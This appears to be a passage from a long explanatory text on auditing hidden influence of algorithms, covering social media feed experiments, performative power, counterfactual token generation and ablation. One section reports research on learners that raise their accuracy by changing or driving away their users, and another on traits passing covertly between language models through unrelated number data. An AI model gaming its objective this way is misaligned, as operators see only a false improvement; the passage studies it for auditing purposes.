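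The precise estimate rules out a large average effect, but the feed could still have influenced users in several ways. Some may have become more hostile to the other party and others less. The chronological feed also changed several things at once. If untrustworthy and uncivil content both polarize people, a feed with more of one and less of the other could leave each person as polarized as before. Splitting the users into groups would not reveal this, because the two effects cancel within each person. To detect them, an experiment would have to change one kind of content at a time.

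People with the chronological feed also used the platform less, by about 21% judging from the University of Texas at Austin's daily averages. Joshua Tucker, one of the project's leaders, told Marketplace (*Virality, algorithms and echo chambers*) that Facebook users with the chronological feed spent more time on Instagram, and that Instagram users with it spent more time on TikTok. If the other app's algorithm has a similar influence, both groups were still influenced by algorithmic feeds, and the difference between the groups understates the influence of either algorithm.

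Tucker and his co-leader, Talia Jomini Stroud, offer further explanations for the null results. Three months may be too short, the platforms had already been around for years, and people get political information elsewhere.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports an experiment in which Twitter users rated, straight after each post, how it made them feel about their own political side and the other one. Posts chosen by the engagement-based algorithm made them feel better about their own side and worse about the other, compared with posts from a chronological timeline. This is compatible with the different result on Facebook, because a reaction to a post may fade long before a survey at the end of three months.

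### A comparison feed that changed during the trial

Guess and colleagues ran their experiment from 24 September to 23 December 2020. During that period Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ordinary feed, which was the comparison condition. Meta made these changes to slow viral content and increase moderation of inflammatory posts, according to Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*.

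Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in Facebook's algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used a separate Meta data set of news links to track what users saw over about a year. Untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by around 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the emergency changes may account for a considerable part of the difference between the feeds, so the result does not show that Facebook's usual algorithm protects people from misinformation.

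A rough calculation shows how much the emergency changes could have affected the result. During the experiment, the algorithmic feed's share of untrustworthy content was 59% of the chronological feed's. If the emergency changes had cut the algorithmic share by 24% throughout, the usual algorithm's share would have been 59/0.76, or 78%, of the chronological feed's, which is still 22% lower. But the drop that Bagchi and colleagues measured began on 3 November, and only 51 of the experiment's 91 days came after that. Adjusting for this, the usual algorithm's share would have been about 32% lower. To account for the whole difference between the feeds, the emergency changes would have had to cut the algorithmic share by 41% for the whole experiment.

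These figures rest on the assumption that both teams measured the same thing, but Bagchi and colleagues rated news outlets, while Guess and colleagues counted every post by users with two or more reports against them. Election misinformation may also have surged in November, in which case the 24% understates the effect of the emergency changes. Those changes may also have affected users with the chronological feed, because they still saw posts from friends whose own feeds had changed.

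Courthouse News reports that the research team published a reply alongside the criticism. Their paper had already acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. That caveat concerns other algorithms, but the critics' objection is that the comparison algorithm itself changed partway through the study. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Facebook had publicly announced changes at the time but that the researchers had not discussed them widely.

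Random assignment makes the two groups alike, but it can't stop the feeds from changing from month to month. The estimate was correct for the feeds people had that autumn. Finding out whether it also describes Facebook's algorithm in an ordinary month requires records of the algorithm's changes, and the exact effects and timing of most of the 63 changes are not public. The attitude results have the same limitation, because they compare a chronological feed with an algorithm that Meta had temporarily altered to reduce the harm critics feared from it.

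### Switching X's feed on and off

In 2023, X (formerly Twitter) let its users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used this setting to run an experiment without the company's help. They recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov, paid them to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and surveyed them before and after. Of the 4,965 who finished, 76% had started on the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% on the chronological one. The experiment therefore tested switching the algorithm on in one group and off in the other:

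| | Chronological at first: stayed | Chronological at first: algorithm switched on | Algorithmic at first: stayed | Algorithmic at first: algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritize issues that Republicans consider important | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Consider the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Do not view President Zelensky of Ukraine positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
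| Follow a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Use X no less than before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |

Switching the algorithm on moved opinions in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21) on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. Switching it off had no significant effect (0.02 standard deviations).

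The published figures support a difference between the two groups, which a significant result in one and a non-significant result in the other would not prove on their own. If switching off undid the effect of switching on, the two effects would add up to zero. They add up to 0.14, which is nearly three standard errors from zero, given the standard error of about 0.05 implied by the P values. The second group was also large enough to detect a reversal, because an effect of −0.12 would be far outside its confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06.

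It is less certain that the direction of the switch caused the difference, because the users who started with the chronological feed had chosen it. They were also older, better educated and more likely to use X for news than the other users. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to match the other's recorded characteristics and found the same asymmetry. They acknowledge that an unrecorded trait, such as a desire for control, could have influenced both the choice of feed and the reaction to it.

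The researchers also found a plausible mechanism. People whose algorithm was switched on began to follow more conservative accounts, especially those of political activists. A browser extension let the researchers see both feeds of the participants who installed it, including the one they weren't using. Among people who started on the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithm ended up with 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feed than those who stayed on it. They would have kept seeing those posts if they had switched back. However, only 599 people were running the extension at the end, and the experiment did not switch the algorithm on and then off again for anyone to see whether their opinions lasted.

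The algorithm's effect depended on which feed users had started with. Relative to the chronological feed, its effect on the index was 0.12 for the quarter of users who had started without the algorithm and −0.02 for the rest. The weighted average is about 0.02, with a standard error of the same size, so an analyst who ignored the starting feed would have reported that X's algorithm had no detectable effect on political opinions.

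Neither switch had a significant average effect on affective polarization or party identification, and the estimates were close to zero. The opinion changes seem to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' opinions hardly changed. The switched-on comparison included 1,206 people, too few to test reliably for such differences between groups, so opposite changes in smaller groups could have gone unnoticed.

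### Influence that outlasts the treatment

The X result may partly explain why the Facebook and Instagram experiments found no change in attitudes. Their participants had used algorithmic feeds before the trial, so the treatment could remove only the algorithm's current influence.

Write Y(past, present) for a person's outcome given the feed they had before the trial and the feed they have during it. The algorithm's total effect on a long-standing user splits into two parts:

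Y(on, on) − Y(off, off) = [Y(on, on) − Y(on, off)] + [Y(on, off) − Y(off, off)]

A switch-off test measures the first bracket. It can't measure the second, which is the influence that remains after the algorithm is switched off, because everyone in both arms was exposed to the algorithm before the test.

Suppose the forum would have 12 visible abusive posts per thousand if it had never used a moderation model. After two years with the model it has 2, partly because most of the people who wrote abuse have left. When the operator switches the model off for a month, the rate rises only to 3. The test measures an effect of −1, but the total effect is −10. The other −9 comes from the departures, and repeated tests like this one could miss it for years.

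A switch-on test avoids this problem, but it detects lasting influence only if that influence develops during the test. For example, abusive users might take six months to leave a newly moderated forum, and a shorter test would miss their departure. The test also needs people who have not already been exposed to the model, and such people are scarce and often unusual on a platform where the algorithm is the default.

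Removing a platform is a stronger treatment than removing its algorithm, because it also removes the accounts people follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite two experiments in which people deactivated Facebook. In 2018, deactivation reduced political polarization. During the 2020 election, it lowered self-reported net votes for Trump, though the result did not meet the significance threshold the researchers set in advance. These effects fit the idea that the algorithm influences people through the accounts they follow, but deactivation also removes everything else on Facebook.

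### Reranking one kind of post

Gauthier and colleagues describe a narrower experiment that Piccardi and colleagues published in 2025. A browser extension rearranged users' algorithmic feeds on X, moving posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to the other party up for some people and down for others. The researchers measured the effect on affective polarization, which the trial of X's whole algorithm had not changed.

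Feelings towards the other party became about two points colder on a 100-point scale when people saw more of these posts and about two points warmer when they saw fewer, according to *Platform-independent experiments on social media*, notes on a commentary about the experiment. The notes suggest that Piccardi and colleagues may have found an effect where the 2020 experiments did not because their experiment changed individual posts instead of a general feature of the platform. The notes also caution that X in its later, less moderated form differs from Facebook and Instagram in 2020.

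The researchers also analyzed the two directions of reranking separately, which kept their effects from canceling out. If they had compared all reranked feeds with ordinary ones, the average change would have been close to zero. Effects could still cancel out between people, since some users may react to hostile posts by feeling sorry for their targets. The two-point average shift could also come from a small change in nearly everyone or a large one in a few.

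### Performative power

In these experiments researchers choose a treatment and then report its average effect. Performative power is a measure of how much a company could change people's behaviour if it wanted to. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner define it as

P = sup_{f ∈ F} (1/|U|) Σ_{u ∈ U} E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

U is the set of people who deal with the company, and F is the set of changes it could make to its algorithm. For each person u, z(u) is their data under current conditions and z_f(u) is what their data would be after change f. dist measures how far apart the two are. For each change in F, the formula averages that distance over everyone in U, then takes the largest average.

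Distances are never negative, so opposite effects add up instead of cancelling. In the earlier example, the strict filter raised each newcomer's probability of staying by 0.6 and lowered each veteran's by the same amount. If z is that probability, performative power is at least 0.6, although the average effect is zero. If z were instead whether a user actually stayed, random variation alone could make performative power positive for a filter that did nothing, as it could with the share of users harmed.

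No experiment can observe both z(u) and z_f(u) for the same person, so researchers estimate a lower bound instead. For a company that ranks content, the bound comes from swapping the first two items on a page. Let Y₀(u) be 1 if user u clicks the item that normally comes first, and let Y₁(u) be the same thing after the swap. The causal effect of position is

β = |(1/|U|) Σ_{u ∈ U} E[Y₁(u) − Y₀(u)]|

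Hardt and Mendler-Dünner prove that β ≤ P if one user's clicks do not affect another's and the company can make the swap. But the absolute value in β is outside the sum, so opposite effects cancel again. A large β therefore proves that a company has power over its users, but β can be zero even when the company has that power. This is probably a small problem for search results, because few people become more likely to click a link when it moves down the page.

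*An engine not a camera* (2024), by Mendler-Dünner and others, measured how the order of online search results affects what people click, without the search company's help. A browser extension randomly rearranged volunteers' search results, and the study recorded which ones they clicked. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that consistently moving the first result down could reduce its traffic by up to 66%.

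The experiment's authors then sketch what this could mean for a competitor of Google that compares shopping prices. Suppose 80% of the site's search referrals come from Google, and 70% of those arrive while the site is one of the top two results. Suppose also that the average effect in those two positions is 0.8 × 0.66, to allow for a weaker effect in second place. Google could then influence

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 ≈ 0.30

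or about 30% of that traffic. This is a thought experiment that combines one measured number with several assumed ones. It does show why neither a large market share nor a strong position effect is enough for power over a competitor, since the result is their product.

The assumption that users don't affect each other is reasonable for a few minutes of searching, but the experiment is too short to detect effects that could build up over a year. In that time, a site that loses two-thirds of its clicks may also lose reviews, links and advertising, which would lower its traffic from people who were never in the experiment.

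Experiments on a platform's features generally require the company's collaboration, which companies rarely give (NYU Center for Social Media and Politics, 2025). Browser extensions let outside researchers randomize what users see without it. An extension can rearrange or hide what the company sends to the browser, but it cannot change how the company's model learns or easily reach people who use only the mobile app.

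### Audits by automated accounts

Auditors can also investigate a platform from outside by creating automated accounts, giving them different histories and comparing what the platform shows them. For example, two accounts might watch the same 50 videos, then one follows the recommendations while the other ignores them. The auditor controls everything about the accounts, so any systematic difference in what they see comes from the system. Gauthier and colleagues cite studies of Google's search engine and of YouTube that found little evidence of "filter bubbles", in which people see only what suits their views. One of the YouTube studies used automated accounts.

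Such an audit measures what the system shows people, not how it affects them. In the feed experiments, Facebook's chronological feed changed the share of untrustworthy content by more than two-thirds without a detectable change in attitudes. On X, the algorithm made conservative posts 20% more likely to appear and posts from news organizations 58% less likely. An automated account would have recorded much the same differences whether users were switching the algorithm on or off, but users' opinions changed in only one of those cases.

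Automated accounts also act only according to a script. The X algorithm seems to have had much of its lasting effect by leading people to follow new accounts. An automated account that follows nobody new would miss this effect, and one scripted to follow every suggested account would exaggerate it. To choose a realistic rule, the auditor needs data on how people respond to suggestions, which the audit was supposed to replace.

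Audits of what a system shows complement experiments on its users. For each of 784 participants, Gauthier and colleagues collected the first 100 posts the person would see in each feed, so they could relate the change in people's opinions to a measured change in content. If an audit finds no difference in content, there is little reason to expect ranking to affect opinions, but if it finds one, researchers still need data on people to learn whether it affects their opinions.

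### Chatbots and heavy users

A trial can randomize access to an AI system, but the participants then decide how much to use it. This problem is especially visible with chatbots, which some people use for a few minutes a week and others for hours a day.

Suppose researchers randomly give 500 people a companion chatbot for a month and give another 500 no chatbot. Afterwards, both groups have an average loneliness score of 40 out of 100. The 50 people who used the chatbot most have an average of 55. There are at least two explanations:

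- The chatbot affected nobody. Lonely people used it more, and the heavy users would have scored 55 without it.
- The chatbot raised the heavy users' loneliness from 45 to 55 and lowered everyone else's by about 1.1 points. The increase and the decrease cancel in the average.

In both cases, the randomized comparison shows the same zero average and heavy users show the same pattern. It would be a mistake to treat the pattern as an effect in the first case, or to treat the zero average as proof of safety in the second.

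The control group has no heavy users to compare with those in the treatment group, but it does contain people who would have become heavy users. If the researchers recorded everyone's habits and loneliness beforehand, they can build a model that predicts heavy use from those records and apply it to both groups. Random assignment makes the predicted heavy users in one group comparable to those in the other. In the second case, the difference between them would be 10 points if the predictions were perfect. If only half of the predicted heavy users became heavy users, it would be 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1.1, or about 4.4 points. This estimate is smaller but still based on random assignment.

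Researchers could instead randomize the amount of use, for example by limiting some people to 20 minutes a day. They should then compare everyone with a limit to everyone without one, whether or not people came near the limit. This comparison gives the average effect of the limit. Splitting the results by predicted use shows whether heavy users benefit from it.

The X experiment had the same problem. The algorithmic feed increased engagement, so the treatment partly determined how much people used X during the trial. Comparing heavy users across the two arms would have compared different kinds of people. Gauthier and colleagues therefore compared participants by assigned feed in their main estimates, including the roughly 15% who said they had not mostly kept to it. As a check, they repeated the analysis controlling for use during the trial, while acknowledging that the treatment could have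 affected it. To estimate the effect on those who did comply, they used random assignment as an instrument for actual feed use and got similar results.

### Designs for effects that spread between people

All these experiments randomized individuals. If a ranking algorithm rewards angry posts, writers may produce more of them, and people with a chronological feed will see those posts too. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* notes that the Facebook experiment could not measure this "general equilibrium" effect. The participants in 2020 were a tiny fraction of Facebook's users, so writers had no reason to change their posts for them. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues more generally that randomized trials work well for outcomes that are independent between individuals, but poorly for questions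 about a whole society, such as whether social media polarizes it.

Interference between users is a stronger objection to randomizing individuals than to randomizing whole groups. In the earlier example, a trial that puts half of a forum's authors under the strict setting finds no difference between the two halves, even though moving everyone from lenient to strict would cut visible abuse by 6 per thousand.

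**Randomizing communities.** A company with 40 similar forums could make the model strict on 20 of them, chosen at random, and lenient on the others. Everyone on a forum then has the same setting, and the difference between the two sets of forums estimates the full effect of −6. This estimate is less precise than one from randomizing individual users, because the experiment has only 40 units, however many users each forum has. If visible abuse varies between forums with a standard deviation of 5, the standard error is 5 × √(1/20 + 1/20), or about 1.6. That is small enough to detect an effect of −6 but not one of −1.

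The communities also have to be separate. Suppose a quarter of what users read comes from the other forums, half of which are strict. Users on strict forums then read posts that are 87.5% under the strict setting, and users on lenient forums read posts that are 12.5% under it. Because that difference is only 75 percentage points, the estimated effect shrinks from −6 to −4.5. On a platform like X, where people follow accounts from everywhere, it may be impossible to find communities with so little contact.

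**Varying the share treated.** The operator can randomize twice, first assigning each forum a share of users to treat and then choosing the users at random. This separates the effect of a person's own treatment from the effect of other people's. Take the earlier case in which a user's own treatment adds 1 and treating everyone else subtracts 3, with a starting outcome of 10:

| Share treated | Untreated users | Treated users |
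|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.7 | 10.7 |
| 50% | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 7.3 | 8.3 |

Within every forum, treated users score 1 higher than untreated users. Across forums, untreated users score 2.4 lower when the share of treated users is 80 percentage points higher, which shows the effect of the share itself. Testing three or more shares is better than testing two, because the effect may not be linear. For example, a forum's customs might change only once most of its members are under the strict setting.

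**Alternating time periods.** An operator with only one forum can toss a coin each day to choose the setting for everyone. Each day gives the outcome with either all users treated or none, so the estimate includes effects that spread between users on the same day.

Tossing the coin daily underestimates the effect if each day's setting also influences later days. Suppose visible abuse moves half the remaining distance each day towards the level that the current setting would eventually produce. Strict and lenient days then differ by 3 per thousand, which is half of the true effect. Tossing the coin weekly brings the estimate to about −5.1, and discarding the first three days of each week brings it to −5.8. But weekly tosses provide only 52 comparisons a year instead of 365.

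The emergency changes of 2020 were an unplanned and uncontrolled version of this design. Meta altered the feed for ordinary users at the same time, and Bagchi and colleagues compared periods. They found a possible 24% effect of the altered algorithm, which the individually randomized experiment had included in its measure of the algorithm's normal behaviour. But the changes came straight after an election, when the supply of political news was also changing. Choosing the dates at random and repeating the switch would have made other events less likely to explain the difference.

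Alternating periods with and without a model cannot reveal influence that never wears off. If people keep following the accounts an algorithm introduced them to, the periods without it will look more and more like the periods with it. If 99% of the influence carries over from one day to the next, and a coin toss decides each day whether a forum uses the model, the measured difference would be only 0.06 where the full effect is 6. Measuring lasting influence requires communities that keep the same setting for a long time, including some that have never had the model.

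## Tests on copies of the model and on its internal parts

An auditor who has a copy of a model can run the same case twice with one thing changed, which no clinical trial can do. If both runs use the same random numbers, any difference between the outputs comes from the change. This avoids the fundamental problem of causal inference for the model's outputs, but not for the people who receive them.

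### Running the same case twice

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two runs can therefore differ even when the model and the prompt are the same. The Gumbel-max method separates the randomness from the probabilities, so an auditor can hold the randomness fixed.

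Suppose the forum's moderation model is a language model with a vocabulary of three words: "keep", "hide" and "remove". It kept a veteran's post, and the auditor wants to know whether it would have kept the same post from a newcomer. The method has four steps:

1. For each word, draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and calculate the noise g = −log(−log u).
2. Add each word's noise to the logarithm of its probability.
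3. Output the word with the highest total.
4. Change "veteran" to "newcomer" in the input, let the model calculate new probabilities, and repeat steps 2 and 3 with the same noise.

| | Keep | Hide | Remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.37 | −0.19 | 1.03 |
| Probability if the author is a veteran | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Total | **−0.33** | −1.39 | −0.58 |
| Probability if the author is a newcomer | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
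| Total | −0.84 | −1.39 | **0.11** |

The model would have removed the post if a newcomer had written it. With fresh noise each time, the method picks each word with exactly the probability the model assigns it, so it does not change the model's normal behaviour.

In longer texts, each token becomes part of the input for the next. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, rerun a text from the point of the change onwards. They save the state of the random number generator at every token, because restarting from the original seed partway through the text would match the random numbers to the wrong tokens.

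Chatzi and colleagues used this method to look for bias in Llama 3 8B-Instruct, a small open model. The model invented census records for 114 people with an income. The researchers then changed each person's sex and regenerated the rest of the record with the same noise. Most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when they became women, and most women's stayed the same or rose when they became men. But the invented men and women had the same median income in the original records, so comparing medians would not have shown a difference.

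The same reruns can separate a direct effect from a total one. Chatzi and colleagues measured the direct effect of sex on income by keeping the person's occupation and the other attributes that came before income, and regenerating only what followed. They measured the total effect by letting the model rewrite those attributes too. Both effects were moderate, and the total effect varied more from person to person.

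An auditor could also find an average effect by changing the sex and drawing fresh noise many times. Reusing the noise shows which individual records change, and it can make averages more precise. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, use it to compare two models. If R and R′ are the models' scores on the same question,

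Var(R − R′ with separate noise) = Var(R − R′ with shared noise) + 2 Cov(R, R′ with shared noise)

Shared noise helps whenever it makes the two models tend to succeed and fail together. In tests on standard benchmarks, it reduced the number of samples needed by up to 75%. The method assumes that the models have the same vocabulary, so it suits an auditor comparing a moderation model before and after an update.

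### The choice of sampler

The result for a single post depends on how the sampler turns random numbers into words. Instead of using Gumbel noise, a sampler could draw one number between 0 and 1 and divide that range into three intervals, one for each word. The order of the intervals then matters. Changing "veteran" to "newcomer" would have these effects on a large number of posts:

| Sampler | Keep becomes hide | Keep becomes remove | Hide becomes remove | All changes |
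|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 5% | 15% | 5% | 25% |
| Intervals in the order keep, hide, remove | 20% | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| Intervals in the order keep, remove, hide | 0% | 20% | 0% | 20% |

All three samplers remove 20% of veterans' posts and 40% of newcomers', so the one the model uses cannot be identified from these rates. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) gives a similar example and proposes a condition called counterfactual stability, which Gumbel-max satisfies. Under this condition, if the original output was i, the rerun cannot produce a different output j unless the change multiplied j's probability by a larger factor than i's.

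Stability is enough to make the answer unique only when there are two possible words. In the table, all three samplers satisfy the stability condition for this change but do not all give the same answer. Haugh and Singal (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, show that Gumbel-max is not the only mechanism that satisfies the condition, so it is the choice of Gumbel-max that makes the answer unique. When the true mechanism is unknown, as with the progress of a disease, they calculate upper and lower bounds on the answer over all possible mechanisms.

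An auditor of software is in a better position, because the sampler is code that somebody can read. Corvelo Benz and colleagues note that the default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used library, is a Gumbel-max sampler. With the real sampler and the recorded noise, the auditor can rerun the program to see what it would have done, without assuming anything about the mechanism.

If nobody recorded the noise, an auditor can still infer which values could have produced the text. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, draw noise at random from those values. An auditor who knew only that the three-word model kept the veteran's post would conclude that it had a 60% chance of keeping a newcomer's, a 30% chance of removing it and a 10% chance of hiding it. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses recovered noise to generate alternative versions of students'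 writing.

Ravfogel and colleagues used their method to look for side effects of editing a model. They changed the weights of GPT2-XL, an older language model, so that it would place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. They then took 500 texts that the original model had written from the opening words of Wikipedia sentences, and regenerated them with the edited model and the inferred noise. Although these texts had nothing to do with the Louvre, they typically changed by 10–15%, measured by edit distance. Of 75 texts that placed the Louvre in Paris, only 54.6% placed it in Rome when regenerated. Asking the edited model only where the Louvre is would have missed the changes to unrelated texts.

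### From the model's output to people's responses

Like audits by automated accounts, these reruns do not show how people respond. The auditor knows that the model would have removed the newcomer's post, but not whether the newcomer would then have left the forum. Similarly, if the auditor reruns a month of posts through a more lenient copy, the copy might leave up 300 more abusive posts, but the log does not contain the replies they would have provoked. The auditor needs experiments on real users, or a simulation of them, to find out about those replies.

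A simulation can give a clear but wrong answer. Oberst and Sontag showed this with a simulator of sepsis treatment. They used 1,000 simulated cases to learn a model of how patients respond, but hid the patients' blood glucose and whether they had diabetes. When they used the model to replay the cases under a new treatment policy, the new policy appeared better than the one in use, but it was worse in the full simulator.

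Looking at individual cases exposed the error. In about 10% of them, the patient had died and the replay predicted that the new policy would have prevented the death. In one such case, the new policy stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low, and the learned model predicted a quick discharge because it had no record of glucose. An auditor could make the same mistake if the simulated users lack some trait that matters to real users.

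### Learners that gain by changing their users

Simulated users are more reliable for studying the learner, because the auditor decides how they respond and can see whether the learner exploits those responses. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies algorithms that change the distribution of their own inputs. A recommender can do this by changing its users' preferences or by driving some users away. If the remaining users are easier to predict, its accuracy rises even though it has not become better at predicting.

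Krueger and colleagues built "unit tests", small environments that check whether a learner improves its performance in this undesirable way. A forum version might offer the moderation model two settings. The mild one classifies 80% of posts correctly every week. The harsh one classifies only 75% correctly, but drives away the users whose posts are hardest to classify, which adds 10 percentage points to the following week's accuracy. A learner that considered only the current users would choose the mild setting, but one that always chose the harsh setting would reach 85%, and its operator would see only an improvement. Replacing the users with a fresh sample every week removes the reward for driving people away. If the learner then switches to the mild setting, the auditor knows that it had chosen the harsh one for that reward.

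In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, learners that used meta-learning, in which an outer process adjusts how the model learns, sometimes failed the tests. So did learners that used Q-learning, which estimates the long-term value of each action. Both kinds passed with a mitigation the researchers had designed. In a toy model of content recommendation, strong meta-learners also improved their performance by changing their users. An incentive of this kind can therefore stay hidden with one learning algorithm and affect behaviour with another, even if the stated objective is the same.

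The tests measure what a learner does when its users can be changed in a particular way, not whether real users would change in that way. A learner that passes might still influence real users in some other way.

### Influence confined to rare states

A model may affect its surroundings only in certain situations. A robot arm can move an object only when it is close enough to touch it. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, measure influence separately for each state s:

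C(s) = I(S′; A | S = s)

Here A is the action, S′ is the next state of the object of interest, and I is mutual information. The same quantity can be computed by measuring how far the distribution of S′ after each action is from the distribution averaged over all actions, then averaging those distances. As with performative power, effects in opposite directions do not cancel.

An average over states can hide influence. Suppose a forum assigns strict or lenient moderation to each thread by coin toss. In 99% of threads the setting makes no difference, and half of those threads are still active the next day. The other 1% are arguments between two rival groups, which are always still active the next day under strict moderation and never under lenient moderation. In those threads C(s) is 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no outcome. The average of C(s) over all threads is 0.01 bits. If the analyst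 ignores the kind of thread, the mutual information between setting and outcome is about 0.00007 bits.

The difference in rates is equally small, since 50.5% of strict threads stay active and 49.5% of lenient ones do. Detecting it with 80% power takes about 78,000 threads. But if the auditor knows which threads are arguments between rivals, ten of those are enough, and they would turn up in about 1,000 threads. Ten are enough because the chance that all of them would match the setting by luck is 1 in 1,024.

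Seitzer and colleagues estimate C(s) by training a neural network to predict the next state from the current state and action. They then compare its predictions for 64 random actions in the same state. In a simulated task where a robot arm picks up an object, they checked the results against an estimate of where the arm could reach within one step. The measure distinguished states with influence from those without it at an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.79 for checking whether the arm and object were touching.

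Their method requires actions that vary within each state, and a deterministic moderation model's actions would not vary this way unless somebody perturbed it. The method also assumes that the state contains everything relevant. If an action's effect flips with an unrecorded coin toss, as in the exclusive-or example, C(s) would be 0 despite the effect. Seitzer and colleagues add that neural networks sometimes fail to learn how actions affect objects, which would make the estimate too low. A positive C(s) shows that the choice of action matters in that state, but not that the model's actual action caused what happened.

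### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A deployed model can also influence other models, because developers train new models on text that older ones wrote. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a trait can pass from one model to another through data that appear to have nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models. It works as follows:

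1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, and have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. They discard any answer that contains something other than numbers and separators.
3. They train a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about the animal.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each, and count the answers that name the teacher's animal.

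The numbers contain no references to animals. A statistical comparison with numbers from an ordinary teacher model might reveal a difference, but not its connection to wolves. Training a student model on the numbers and then questioning it can reveal the trait.

However, the result depends heavily on how the researchers train the student. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a cheap training method that leaves the original weights alone and adds a small correction to them. The correction's "rank" limits how complex it can be. They also varied the system prompt, a standing instruction that tells the model, for example, that it is Qwen or ChatGPT. The student in this table was a version of Qwen, which named the wolf 8.9% of the time before training:

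| System prompt in training | System prompt in the test | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
| Qwen | ChatGPT | 16.8% | 18.8% | 19.9% | 15.5% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 61.0% | 97.9% | 95.7% | 17.9% |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

The trait passed on most strongly at intermediate LoRA ranks and when the two prompts matched. It disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights instead of using LoRA. The best rank was 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, while a preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank. Llama 3.1 showed no subliminal learning.

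The rates of 16–20% in the second row may come from the ChatGPT prompt itself rather than from weak transfer, because they hardly change with rank. An auditor should therefore also train a control student on numbers from a teacher without the trait, and test both students with the same prompt. The auditor should also generate several data sets with different seeds, because Nief and colleagues found that the random seed used to generate the numbers mattered much more than the seed used in training.

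Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile artifact and an unstable channel for passing on traits. This is well supported for the open models they tested, but Cloud and colleagues found strong and consistent effects when they trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's service. Those results remain unexplained because OpenAI does not disclose its training method. Fragility also makes a negative test result less reassuring, because a student trained at rank 8 with the wrong prompt would show no effect, while another developer who happened to use the right combination could get a student that names the wolf 98% of the time.

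### Components that compensate for each other

An auditor with access to a model's weights can also use ablation, which means removing an internal component and seeing whether the output changes. But if other components compensate, the output may hardly change even though the component was important. Similarly, visible abuse hardly changes during a raid when the moderation model becomes stricter.

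A language model's layers each add something to a running total, which determines a score, or logit, for every possible next token. Suppose one component adds 2.0 to the logit for "remove". When the auditor ablates it, later layers respond by adding 1.7 more than before:

total effect = direct effect + compensation = −2.0 + 1.7 = −0.3

Someone who saw only the drop of 0.3 would underestimate the component's contribution. The auditor measures the direct effect by ablating the component while holding all later components at their values from the original run, and measures the total effect by ablating it and letting the later components respond. The difference between the two effects is the compensation, or self-repair.

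*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that ablating one of a language model's attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, caused another layer to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and might be expected to teach it to cope with damage. The paper also found that some late layers normally reduce the score of the most likely token. If they reduce it less after an ablation, the score partly recovers.

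*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) examined single attention heads, the parts of an attention layer. Over a million tokens of text, it compared each head's direct effect with the change in logits after ablation, which replaced the head's output with its output on a different text. In Pythia-1B, a small open model, many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete, and ablation still caused a small, noticeable change. Some heads in the last layer showed it too, so later attention layers cannot fully explain it. The model's final normalization step, which rescales whatever remains after ablation, may also contribute.

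More recent work uses pairs of interventions to locate an influence. Nief and colleagues switched the LoRA correction on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, and most of the student's preference for the teacher's animal returned. When they switched it on everywhere except at that word, the preference almost disappeared. They caution that parts of the correction may interfere with each other, so a smaller set of the remaining parts might still produce a strong effect, even though all of them together produced a weak one.

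The researchers also copied internal activity from a student model with the preference into a model without it. The preference appeared when they copied the activity at many positions in the text, but not when they copied it only at the last position before the answer. An auditor who tested only that last position would have found no influence. The result suggests that attention has to process the signal before it can affect the answer.

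## How to design an audit that can find hidden influence

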